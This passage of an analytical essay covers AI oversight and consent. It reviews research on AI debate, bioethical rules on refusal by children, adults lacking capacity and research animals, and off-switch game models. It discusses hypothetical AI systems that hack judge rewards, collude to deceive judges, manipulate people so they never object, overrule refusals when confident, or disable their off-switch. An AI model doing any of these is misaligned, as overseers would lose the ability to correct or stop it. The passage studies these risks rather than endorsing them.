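The judge may not have to read much. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate where one side writes out a whole calculation and the other points to a single wrong step. For a calculation with a million elementary steps, the judge has to read only about 23 bits. About twenty of them identify the disputed step, and the other three give its inputs and output.

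Both results assume that each side makes the best available statement at every turn. A liar can win if the opponent misses the reply that would expose the lie. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Debate is also harder when chance is involved. If a river followed fixed rules, two systems could debate its next fifty years by repeatedly halving the period, as they did with the primes. But real rivers depend on the weather, and a dishonest system could choose each day's rainfall so that no single day looks odd, even though the fifty years as a whole would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues found no natural way to debate this kind of simulation, so debate may not help the mill owner much with her fifty-year floods.

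Human judges also differ from H. They tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and may lose track of a long debate even if they could follow each step on its own. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments where each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their combined verdict was unreliable.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The rival must also find the weak step. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest system breaks an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of which is false. Its rival may detect that there is a flaw but be unable to locate it, so it has nothing to show the judge. The dishonest system may be unable to locate the flaw either. According to Brown-Cohen and his coauthors, this has already happened in debate experiments without anyone designing it.

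One remedy is to make the first system write out its whole argument in a form people could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), this lets the side with the correct answer win with a limited amount of computation. But the programmer's agent would have to document every part of its code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance, which gives up much of the advantage of following a single line of argument.

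In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, the first system (the prover) breaks its claim into smaller ones. The rival (the estimator) assigns each a probability, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the two debate that smaller claim in the same way.

Suppose the agent argues that its plan is safe using a hundred claims, all of which must be true. The rival suspects that one is false but can't tell which, so it gives each a 99 percent probability. If the agent doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong. But a hundred independent claims, each 99 percent likely, would all be true only about 37 percent of the time. The agent therefore loses because it can't establish that the plan is safe.

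An honest agent with a hundred true claims could lose in the same way if it couldn't prove them one by one. The protocol reliably accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. A program with many overlapping tests might have such an argument, because no single test matters much. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from incorrect ones.

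Brown-Cohen and his coauthors prove that, under their assumptions, an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation. A version dated July 2026 corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. For someone deciding whether to give permission, the protocol at least errs in the safer direction. If she wrongly turns down a good plan, she loses its benefits, but nobody has acted on her without permission.

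### Experiments with weaker judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people and language models questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters could read the stories and quote them, and software checked that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48 and 76 percent.

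The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Human judges were right 78 percent of the time in this setup, and AI judges 54 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, while making the single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. A very persuasive system may therefore be less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

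But the debates may have helped these judges mainly by giving them quotations they could not otherwise see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included mathematics, coding and logic problems where nothing was hidden from the AI judges. Debate still beat a single adviser, but weaker judges did little or no better with a debate than alone. A single adviser that could choose which answer to defend was equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

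More recent studies with human judges used scientific and technical claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and compared those who began with mainstream views to those who began as skeptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose topics most people know little about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about them. In the table, the first figure in each pair is accuracy without help, or before the debate or consultation, and the second is accuracy afterward.

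| Human judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, skeptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

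Debate did better than a single adviser in every row, although the difference among the skeptics could easily be due to chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to single advisers, because experimenters usually make them defend the wrong answer half of the time. The judges in the last row were choosing between two statements, so debate took them from somewhat worse than a coin toss to somewhat better. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but few people would agree to something irreversible at that level of accuracy.

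*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about relying on a single adviser. When people weren't confident about a question, an AI was as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. People who were already confident of the truth resisted falsehoods better, but 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

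*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. In tests of five pairs of stronger and weaker models on coding and logic problems, a critic's objections helped the judge in three pairs, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the idea behind debate, because a critic who points to a specific mistake is useful mainly to a judge who then checks it.

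Debate may also help during training, when a system has thousands of chances to learn what its judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its answers. The model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was only about two percentage points higher, at 74.7 percent, but it didn't decline afterward as it had without the critic. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time.

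None of these experiments involved a judge as far below the debaters as people might be below a superintelligent system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how oversight changes with the gap in ability by having models of different strengths play four games that simulate oversight. Ability was measured with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below another can expect to score about one point in eleven games. When the overseen system was 400 points ahead, the estimated success rate of oversight was about 52 percent in debate and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three games. These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger system. The success rate fell further as the overseen system grew stronger. Simple games are a rough guide to real oversight, but the results give no reason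 to think that a method that works across a small gap will also work across a large one.

### True facts and acceptable outcomes

Suppose the mill owner hears two systems debate the new flow and becomes confident that every item on the list is true. She no longer has to take the first system's word for it, so she has a much better basis for deciding.

She still has to decide whether a drier cellar is worth the loss of the pool, and she could ask the systems to debate that too. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where a traveler should go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each statement gives the traveler a fact that might change her mind, but the debate relies on her own preference for warm places.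 A traveler who simply booked whatever the winning system recommended would be deferring to it.

Even a completely true list could leave out the mayfly. The omission is irrelevant if the systems are debating whether anything on the list is false, so W would do better to ask for a debate about the whole plan, including whether she should accept the new flow. A rival that knows about the mayfly and expects her to care could then win by mentioning it. Even then, a fact will stay hidden if neither system knows it, or if neither expects it to change her mind.

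People can sometimes check reasoning that contains words they don't understand. Irving and colleagues give an example from advanced mathematics, and a simpler one uses the made-up word "blorn". Suppose the programmer has established that her agent will delete only blorn records, and that every blorn record is at least ten years old. She can conclude that it will delete only records that are at least ten years old. But if all she has established is that it will delete all the blorn records, she still has very little idea what she would be permitting. The check has to end in a statement she understands, which again requires translating the machine's concepts.

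### Second opinions and shared mistakes

A patient whose surgeon recommends an operation on her spine may consult a second surgeon. She can't fully judge either surgeon's reasoning, but their agreement is reassuring if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each surgeon overlooks a certain danger 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it only 1 percent of the time. But if they rely on the same scan, and overlook the danger only when the scan fails to show it, both will overlook it 10 percent of the time and the second opinion won't help catch it.

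The two sides in an AI debate are often copies of one model, as they were in the studies by Carro and by Kenton and Janzer. Irving and colleagues recommend this because a much stronger system might tell lies that its rival can't refute, and copies are equally strong. They also suggest letting each system see some of the other's internal activity.

Copies can still be useful opponents because debate relies more on opposed incentives than on independent minds. If the first system knows that its plan will kill the mayfly and hides this, its copy probably knows too and can win by saying so. But if the first system has never considered the mayfly, its copy probably hasn't either. Debate between copies is therefore probably better at exposing lies than shared mistakes. Debate also depends on the copies remaining opponents, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might work together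 to deceive the judge.

A rival that argues against the agent's plans could help the programmer much less if it shares the agent's blind spots. When the agent chose its words to win her agreement, she accepted 475 good plans and 450 bad ones. Suppose a rival then talks her out of 360 of the bad plans and, by mistake, 45 of the good ones. She is left with 430 good plans and 90 bad ones, so about 83 percent of the plans she accepts are good. If the rival shares most of the agent's blind spots and talks her out of only 90 bad plans, along with the same 45 good ones, the figure is about 54 percent.

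A rival from another company might have different blind spots from the programmer's agent, but this isn't guaranteed, since both systems may have learned from much of the same text. The rival might also be weaker, and Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a critic no better than the judge doesn't help. The programmer may have to choose between a rival as able as her agent and one that makes different mistakes.

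She can partly test for this. Suppose she takes twenty old plans, each with one mistake she already knows about, and asks each system to find the mistakes. If each system misses four, and their misses are unrelated, she should expect about one mistake that both miss. If they miss the same four, the second system has found nothing that the first did not. But she can run this test only with mistakes that people have recognized, and two systems that miss different mistakes in the test might still both miss the ones that nobody has noticed.

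## Refusal by those who cannot give informed consent

The programmer may be unable to check step fourteen, but she can still reject it. Her rejection could bind the agent even if she knows too little to give informed consent, because people are often entitled to refuse things they cannot validly consent to.

### A mistaken no

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who, because of a misunderstanding, refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability. The doctors have no time to convince him of his mistake. If an equally bad mistake had led him to agree, they would have reason to doubt his consent. Yet they may not strap him to the bed on the grounds that his refusal is uninformed.

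Some philosophers would allow force in somewhat similar cases. Julian Savulescu argued that force may override a person's mere desire but not a rational one. Joel Feinberg thought the state could stop people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary.

Others defend current practice. The encyclopedia associates Estlund and Gunderson with the view that a person's refusal of an intervention in their body is often binding even when it isn't autonomous, and Enoch with the view that autonomy here just means sovereignty. But if autonomy means sovereignty, it can't explain what falls within a person's domain. A doctor can probably look at a mole on a man's cheek from across her desk without asking him, but she may not examine his testicles without asking, even if both exams affect his plans equally.

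A simpler explanation is that consent changes what people may do, while refusal leaves it as it was. If a woman refuses to lend a traveller her car because she wrongly believes the brakes are broken, he still doesn't have permission to take it. Her misunderstanding can't invalidate her refusal, because the refusal didn't have to change what he was allowed to do.

This explains why a mistaken refusal isn't permission, but not why it should stop someone who could otherwise act without permission. Paramedics may treat an unconscious woman who has agreed to nothing. If she wakes up and pushes them away, they need a stronger justification, because they can no longer assume that she would agree, and they would have to use force to treat her. So refusal also weakens the justifications that people rely on when they can't get consent.

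Refusals about one's own body may be especially strong. The encyclopedia quotes Gerald Dworkin's remark that he can move out of a house he doesn't like but not out of his body. It also cites Judith Thomson's point that touching an unwilling person is a greater wrong than touching his shoes. The programmer's database is even less closely connected to her body than her shoes are, so her refusal must rest on other grounds, such as her company's ownership of the database and its decision to put her in charge.

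Honoring mistaken refusals also protects people whose refusals aren't mistaken. Suppose doctors could override any patient they judged to be confused, and that of 100 patients who refuse surgery, 20 have misunderstood something important. The doctors spot 18 of them, but wrongly conclude that 16 of the other 80 are confused. They would then operate on 34 people against their will, including 16 who had understood. A more capable S might make fewer of these errors, but W would usually have to take S's word for that.

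### Children in research

In the United States, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Children* (1977) recommended that researchers obtain the assent of children aged seven or older as well as their parents' permission, because children of that age can generally understand a study's procedures and broad purpose. It set no minimum age for objecting, so a toddler too young to assent could still end her participation by objecting.

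The Commission's one exception let parents override a child's objection if the research offered a direct benefit that was important to the child's health or well-being and wasn't available elsewhere. The Commission thought overriding an objection would become harder to justify as the child matured, and suggested bringing in a third party when a school-age child and her parents disagreed.

The federal rules, which date from 1983, follow this only in part. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), assent means affirmative agreement, and failure to object doesn't count. Instead of applying a fixed age, a review board decides whether the children can assent, given their ages, maturity and psychological state. It can allow the research without their assent if their abilities are too limited for them to be consulted, if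 the research offers the kind of benefit the Commission described, or in circumstances where it could waive an adult's consent. But these rules don't cover objections by children who are too young to assent.

Suppose three children refuse a needle. The first is a nine-year-old with leukemia who would receive a new drug available only in a trial. The board and her parents may go ahead despite her refusal. The second is a healthy nine-year-old in a study of growth. If the board has required assent, his refusal keeps him out. The third is a healthy two-year-old in the same study, who screams and pulls her arm away. Under the Commission's rule, the researchers would have to stop. Under the regulations, the board could decide that a two-year-old can't reasonably be consulted, and then nothing in this part of the rules would require the researchers to stop.

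Sibley, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *Developing a new justification for assent*, reject the usual reasons for seeking young children's assent, which are their rights, their best interests and their developing autonomy. They appeal instead to the parents' role in teaching a child to become autonomous, and to respect for the child's moral worth. This could explain why researchers should ask the girl with leukemia even if others can overrule her answer. It gives less support to binding refusals, since parents can teach a child to make decisions without always letting her have her way. But a child whose answers are always overruled may learn that they don't matter.

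### Adults who show resistance

When an adult in England or Wales can't consent to research, section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids researchers to do anything to which the participant "appears to object", including by showing signs of resistance. The Act covers people aged 16 and over, according to the Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act*.

The rule depends on whether the person appears to object, so researchers don't have to work out whether he understands what he is resisting. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia in a sleep study pulls off the sensors taped to her head because she thinks they are insects. The researchers must leave them off. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave, they must withdraw her from the project without delay. They must also assume that her interests outweigh those of science and society.

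The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) recognize an exception for procedures that protect the participant from harm. If a wire has wound itself around a participant's neck, a nurse may remove it while she struggles. The Act's exceptions extend beyond such emergencies, since they also cover anything intended to prevent or reduce pain or discomfort, which might include an experimental painkiller.

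Earlier refusals count too. If the woman said before she became ill that she never wanted to take part in research, and hasn't withdrawn the statement, researchers who know about it must not include her, even if she now seems happy to join in. If she once said she would love to take part, they still can't ignore her resistance now unless one of the exceptions applies.

### Animals that can walk away

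MRI scanners are loud and cramped, so vets usually anesthetize animals before scanning them. The neuroscientist Gregory Berns wanted to study awake dogs. He explains in the Star Tribune's *Dogs are people, too* that his team adapted a children's consent form, which each dog's owner signed. The researchers used no sedation or restraints, and a dog that didn't want to be in the scanner could leave.

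In *Functional MRI in Awake Unrestrained Dogs*, Berns, Brooks and Spivak (2012) used rewards to train two dogs to keep their heads still to within a millimeter. They later added eleven dogs. In eight of the thirteen, a part of the brain involved in reward responded more to a hand signal for food than to one for no food. The team concluded in *Replicability and Heterogeneity of Awake Unrestrained Canine fMRI Responses* (2013) that such scans cause dogs minimal stress. In a study by other researchers, *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog*, fifteen dogs could leave at any time by a custom-made ramp.

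The dogs can leave, but unlike the human volunteers to whom Berns compares them, they cannot know that they are in a study or give others permission to scan them. The owner gives permission and can later withdraw the dog, according to Emory University's *Consent to Enroll Your Dog in a Research Study* (2014).

Pepper and Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that dogs can't consent, because consenting means intending to waive a right and a dog presumably has no idea that it has rights. This is true even when the dog has all the information it needs, as it may when choosing between a walk in the sun and a rest in the shade. A dog can still assent, by willingly going along with something, or dissent, usually by resisting, hiding or refusing to move.

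Philosophers also disagree about why an animal's dissent matters. *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?* (Kantin and Wendler, 2015) distinguishes reasons based on welfare from reasons based on agency. Kantin and Wendler think researchers have welfare-based reasons to consider every research animal's dissent, and sometimes to respect it. Agency-based reasons concern control over one's own life, and they think these apply at least to chimpanzees. The distinction affects what researchers may do about dissent. If a struggling chimpanzee's distress were the only problem, a painless sedative might solve it, but a sedative doesn't give the chimpanzee any control.

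Pepper and Healey go further than Kantin and Wendler in one respect, because they think keeping animals in research facilities as test subjects violates their basic rights, even if the animals cooperate. But they limit which refusals are binding. In one of their cases, Dan feeds a stray cat called Hubert during a Canadian winter and invites him indoors, but Hubert sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. They think Dan must leave him there, even though he could get frostbite or be hit by a car, because Hubert understands the dangers of his ordinary life well enough to decide.

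Then a deadly virus spreads among the local cats. Dan can have Hubert vaccinated with little pain and no harmful side effects, but only by catching him against his will. Pepper and Healey think Dan may do this, because Hubert can't understand viruses or vaccines. Hubert's wishes still count for something, since capture will upset him and getting his way may be good for him in itself. They could be decisive if less were at stake. Another cat, Sorensen, is terrified of the vet and needs an operation for a condition that isn't life-threatening, so his owner may do better to let him live with some discomfort.

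### What makes a refusal effective

These rules and proposals differ in how easily the weaker party can object and in who may overrule the objection.

| Case | What counts as refusal | When others may go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Children, the 1977 Commission | An objection at any age | The child may get an important benefit available only in research |
| Children, US federal rules | Failing to agree, if the board requires assent | The same benefit, or where the board could waive an adult's consent |
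| Adults without capacity, England and Wales | Any apparent objection | To protect the person from harm, or to prevent or reduce pain or discomfort |
| Dogs in Berns's study | Leaving the scanner | No exception in the study's rules |
| Animals, Pepper and Healey | Active resistance, in most cases | The animal can't understand an important reason for acting |

The open exit in Berns's scanner helps a dog that wants to stop only if five conditions hold. The dog must know that it can leave, have somewhere tolerable to go, and have a way to object that comes naturally to dogs, such as getting up and walking out. The researchers must notice the objection and let the dog go without punishing it. The same conditions seem to matter for people, and any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

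Some participants in Tam and colleagues' review didn't realize that taking part was voluntary. They could speak, and their doctors might well have respected a refusal, but the participants may never have thought of refusing. A dog is harder to inform, because the only way it can learn that it is allowed to leave is by leaving. A dog that has spent weeks earning treats for lying still may never have tried to leave.

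A refusal is also of little use if it leads to something intolerable. Pepper and Healey say that an animal's assent isn't valid if people get it by threatening violence or deprivation. But one of their examples of assent is a dog that reluctantly accepts a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen. The dog's assent seems valid if its owner just wants to keep mud off the carpet, but much less so if she uses the kitchen as a punishment. A bad alternative doesn't always invalidate an agreement, since people validly consent to surgery when they would otherwise die. It undermines the agreement more when S has made the alternative bad or withholds a better one.

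Training can make the third condition, that W can object in its own terms, fail. According to Johnson's *A new strategy for animal research*, researchers can override an animal's dissent, train the animal so that dissent doesn't arise, or change the research. Suppose a monkey learns to hold out its arm for a needle in return for fruit. It may have stopped fearing the needle, or it may still be afraid and have learned that pulling away gets it nothing. The outstretched arm doesn't show which. It would be more reassuring if the monkey still pulled away sometimes, for instance when the needle was larger than usual. In an abstract published by Dalhousie University (2016), Andrew Fenton is more hopeful about such training, and suggests that some animals may come to understand a procedure well enough for talk of consent to make sense.

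People could lose this ability too. An AI system that predicts the programmer well might phrase every request so that she never wants to object. Her reject button would then protect her no better than the monkey's freedom to pull away protects the monkey. *Consent across power differentials* suggests that respecting someone's wishes partly means giving them room to change their mind and to notice things that weren't apparent when they agreed.

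Others may fail to notice an objection even when W makes it clearly. A dog lab at Transylvania University tells owners that it looks for whining, staying close to the door and declining to participate. If a dog shows these signs, the researchers take a five-to-ten-minute break and try once more, then stop for good if the dog is still unhappy. A lab that watched only for growling would miss the dog waiting by the door. Similarly, an agent that checks only whether the programmer pressed "approve" will miss her objection if she writes "please leave step fourteen for now" in a comment.

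Finally, S has to obey W's refusal without making W suffer for it. Suppose a man with dementia is doing well on an experimental drug but starts to resist the weekly blood tests. If leaving the study meant losing the drug, his dislike of needles could harm his health. Under the Mental Capacity Act, researchers must withdraw him from the project if he shows that he wants to leave, but they needn't stop the treatment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that stopping would put his health at significant risk.

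None of these conditions requires W to be as intelligent as S or to share S's concepts. But they help only with acts that W can notice, or that someone has described to W. A dog can walk away from a noisy scanner, but it has no reason to walk away from a dangerous dose of radiation that it can't feel. The mill owner can object when her pool gets shallow, but not when the groundwater changes and nobody has told her.

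### When a refusal does grave harm

If Dan had respected Hubert's refusal, Hubert might well have died because he lacked a fact he could never have understood. Conitzer's ants would be in the same position if they drove off humans who had brought an antifungal. Anyone who thinks Dan should catch Hubert needs to explain why a superintelligent system shouldn't treat people the same way, since it could often truthfully say that they don't understand its reasons.

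Dan has much more in his favor than superior understanding. The virus is deadly, the injection is nearly harmless, and Hubert will soon be back on the street. Any vet can confirm that the virus exists. Sorensen's case shows that the argument weakens quickly when less is at stake. When S wants to override W, the danger may be just as great, but S's own prediction may be the only evidence of it.

People also differ from Hubert in that S can warn them of a danger it can't explain, and they can tell S in advance which dangers to protect them from even if they later object. If the mill owner has done that, S may be able to rely on her earlier decision, whereas Dan can never have such a decision from Hubert.

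If S is right about the danger and the mill owner still says no, she may die because S did as she asked. Doctors accept that outcome when a competent Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, but the rules for people without capacity don't require them to. The American and English rules mostly allow others to override a refusal for the sake of the person who refuses, and not for the sake of science or the researchers. The main exception is the American waiver of assent. So for someone who really can't understand the choice, these practices support a strong presumption in favor of the refusal rather than an absolute veto. Others may override the refusal to protect the person from serious harm. By this standard, S may not override W's refusal merely to speed up S's own work or to bring W some small improvement.

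### What happens after a no

A refusal is supposed to leave things as they were, but someone has to decide what that means. Suppose the mill owner turns down the new flow and then a drought begins. The system can leave the river's gates where they are, which will shrink her stream by half, or keep her stream at its usual level by taking water from her neighbor. She refused the new flow without choosing between these options.

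The encyclopedia describes policies under which hospitals test all incoming patients for HIV unless they decline, or take organs from people who have died unless they objected in advance. Defenders think these policies respect people's authority over themselves as long as opting out is easy. Opting out is harder for someone who doesn't know about the policy or can't understand the notice.

A stronger party could also change what happens if the weaker party refuses, before asking for permission. Suppose the programmer's agent moves half of her records to a new format overnight, then asks whether it should move the rest. If she refuses, she is left with a database that barely works. The agent could describe stopping there as respecting her decision, but she never had the chance to refuse the first half.

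In simple cases, the default should be that S does nothing to W's body or property, because W hasn't waived those rights. Someone other than S should set the default before S asks. For the programmer, the default is the database as it was the previous evening. But in the drought, leaving the gates alone and moving them both affect somebody's water, so the neighbors need a court or a water board to decide who is entitled to what. If doing nothing would be disastrous and W can't answer, as with the unconscious woman, it makes more sense to do what keeps W's options open until W can answer.

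### Refusing for oneself and blocking others

The encyclopedia's rule about refusing medical treatment makes an exception for severe danger to third parties. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* notes that the US Supreme Court held in 1905 that a state could require people to be vaccinated against smallpox. Someone who refuses that vaccine may endanger other people as well as himself. Pepper and Healey specify that only Hubert will suffer if he goes without his vaccine. If he might infect other cats, Dan would have a reason to catch him that didn't depend on whether Hubert could understand the danger.

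Other refusals don't concern the refuser's own body or property. Suppose the people of the valley want to build a flood wall on public land that takes nothing from the mill owner, and she objects. She may deserve a hearing and a vote, but building the wall doesn't require her to waive a right, so her objection isn't a veto. If she had a veto, everyone else would need one too. In a valley of 1,000 people, if each had an independent 1 percent chance of refusing any given plan, only about one plan in 23,000 would pass. The valley could almost never change anything, even if nearly everyone wanted to.

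The hardest cases involve both kinds of refusal, such as when the valley can be saved only by flooding the mill owner's field. It might be right to flood it anyway, but her neighbors would then owe her compensation and could not claim that she had authorized it. They should be wary of letting S decide alone that other people's needs outweigh her refusal, since S can probably find someone who would benefit from almost anything it wants to do.

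### Why silence is not permission

A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't protest has usually consented. He knows what is about to happen and that he can object, and people in a clinic understand silence as agreement. The encyclopedia contrasts this with cases where no convention makes silence count as agreement. It says that some philosophers regard "presumed consent" in those cases as a fiction.

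Suppose the river system writes to 100 landowners that it will change the flow unless they object within a week. Forty of them would mind, but only ten of those read the notice in time, understand it and object. Of the ninety who stay silent, thirty, or one in three, would have objected. The other sixty don't mind, but none of the ninety has waived any right.

In the practices described here, the weaker party can sometimes stop what others have permitted, but people generally don't treat its silence as permission. Parents and a review board permit research on a child, the Mental Capacity Act requires an approved project, and an owner signs the consent form for a dog.

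Pepper and Healey give silence a larger role with animals. They think an animal's willing assent can itself make an act permissible, and that an animal may sometimes assent just by letting something happen. But they ask for stronger evidence of assent when more is at stake. A dog that lies still while being stroked may have assented to it, but a horse that merely tolerates a rider hasn't assented to being ridden.

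## Whether a more capable party has reason to obey a refusal

A refusal protects W only if S obeys it. The rules for patients, children and research dogs depend on researchers obeying them, or on someone making them obey. If S is far more capable than W, it might be able to ignore a refusal with little consequence to itself, so it matters whether S has any reason of its own to stop.

### A machine that can be switched off

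AI researchers have long worried that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a machine that would have a reason to let people switch it off. In their model, a robot has thought of something to do for a person. It can act immediately, disabling its off switch if necessary, or switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure whether the act would help or harm her.

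If the person at the switch always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision, because she will allow the act if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain that the act is good. It learns from her decision whether the act is good. If lightning triggered the switch instead, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off and would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

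But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, since the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler could hardly tell if something was wrong.

### How much error the machine tolerates

A simplified version of the game shows when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose the programmer's agent has a plan for her database that is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise, where p is at least one half. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks her, she misjudges the plan with probability e, whether it is good or bad.

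If the agent acts without asking, it can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If it asks, it gains 10 when the plan is good and she approves it, and loses 10 when the plan is bad and she approves it by mistake. It can expect

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

The agent should ask her and defer to her answer only if her error rate, e, is below 1 − p, the agent's own error rate if it always acted.

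| Agent's confidence in its plan (p) | Value of acting | Value of asking if she errs 20% of the time | Most error the agent tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 1% |

The programmer is an equally good judge in every row, but the agent defers to her when it is 60 percent sure of its plan and goes ahead without her when it is 95 percent sure.

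Asking her first wouldn't help her if the agent then decided whether to listen. Of 1,000 plans that are each 95 percent likely to be good, she would refuse about 230 (190 good and 40 bad). A plan she refuses still has about an 83 percent chance of being good, so the agent does better on average by overruling her.

Deference of this kind tends to weaken as the capability gap grows. A more capable agent is usually surer of its plans, so it tolerates fewer errors from the person judging them. Its plans are also usually harder to judge, so that person makes more errors. But the system that manages the river may know far more hydrology than the mill owner and still be unsure whether she would rather have a dry cellar or a pool for her children. Deference is also stronger when a bad plan would do more harm. If a bad plan caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, an agent that was 95 percent sure of its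 plan would defer to someone who erred up to about 34 percent of the time.

The result also depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model someone who errs mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to wait than a fixed error rate would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less reason to allow a switch-off if the person is irrational and the robot is very certain what they want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that earlier work treated an irrational person as someone who tries to do as badly as possible, an assumption that fits poorly with a programmer who misreads a plan.

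Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the machine permanently uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. They also assume that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it could learn this in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself.

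### Learning when to disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives many orders from one person. The robot uses the orders to work out what she wants, then does whatever seems best given those wants, even if she ordered something else. If it has the right model of her, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and it does better unless her orders are always the best ones. But it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway.

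Disobeying a person can go badly if the robot's model of what they want is wrong. In some simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a model that lacked some of the features the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

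An ontology gap could easily cause a model to leave out features in this way. If the river system has no concept for what the mill owner values about the millrace, her refusals will look like random errors, and the more of them it sees, the less it will respect her judgment. Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard that might help, in which a robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often a person's orders make sense in terms of the preferences it can represent. If too many don't, it assumes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. They think machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

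### When each side knows something

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that the robot may have reason not to ask the person, even if the person always reasons well and both want the same outcome.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if nobody runs the code, and otherwise it is as follows:

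| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the best she can do is say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. She can also then infer that the code is new when the assistant asks.

In a quarter of cases, the policy that does better on average has the assistant run old code on version 2.0, which she would have refused if she had known. She might agree to the whole policy in advance, but the game doesn't require the assistant to ask her.

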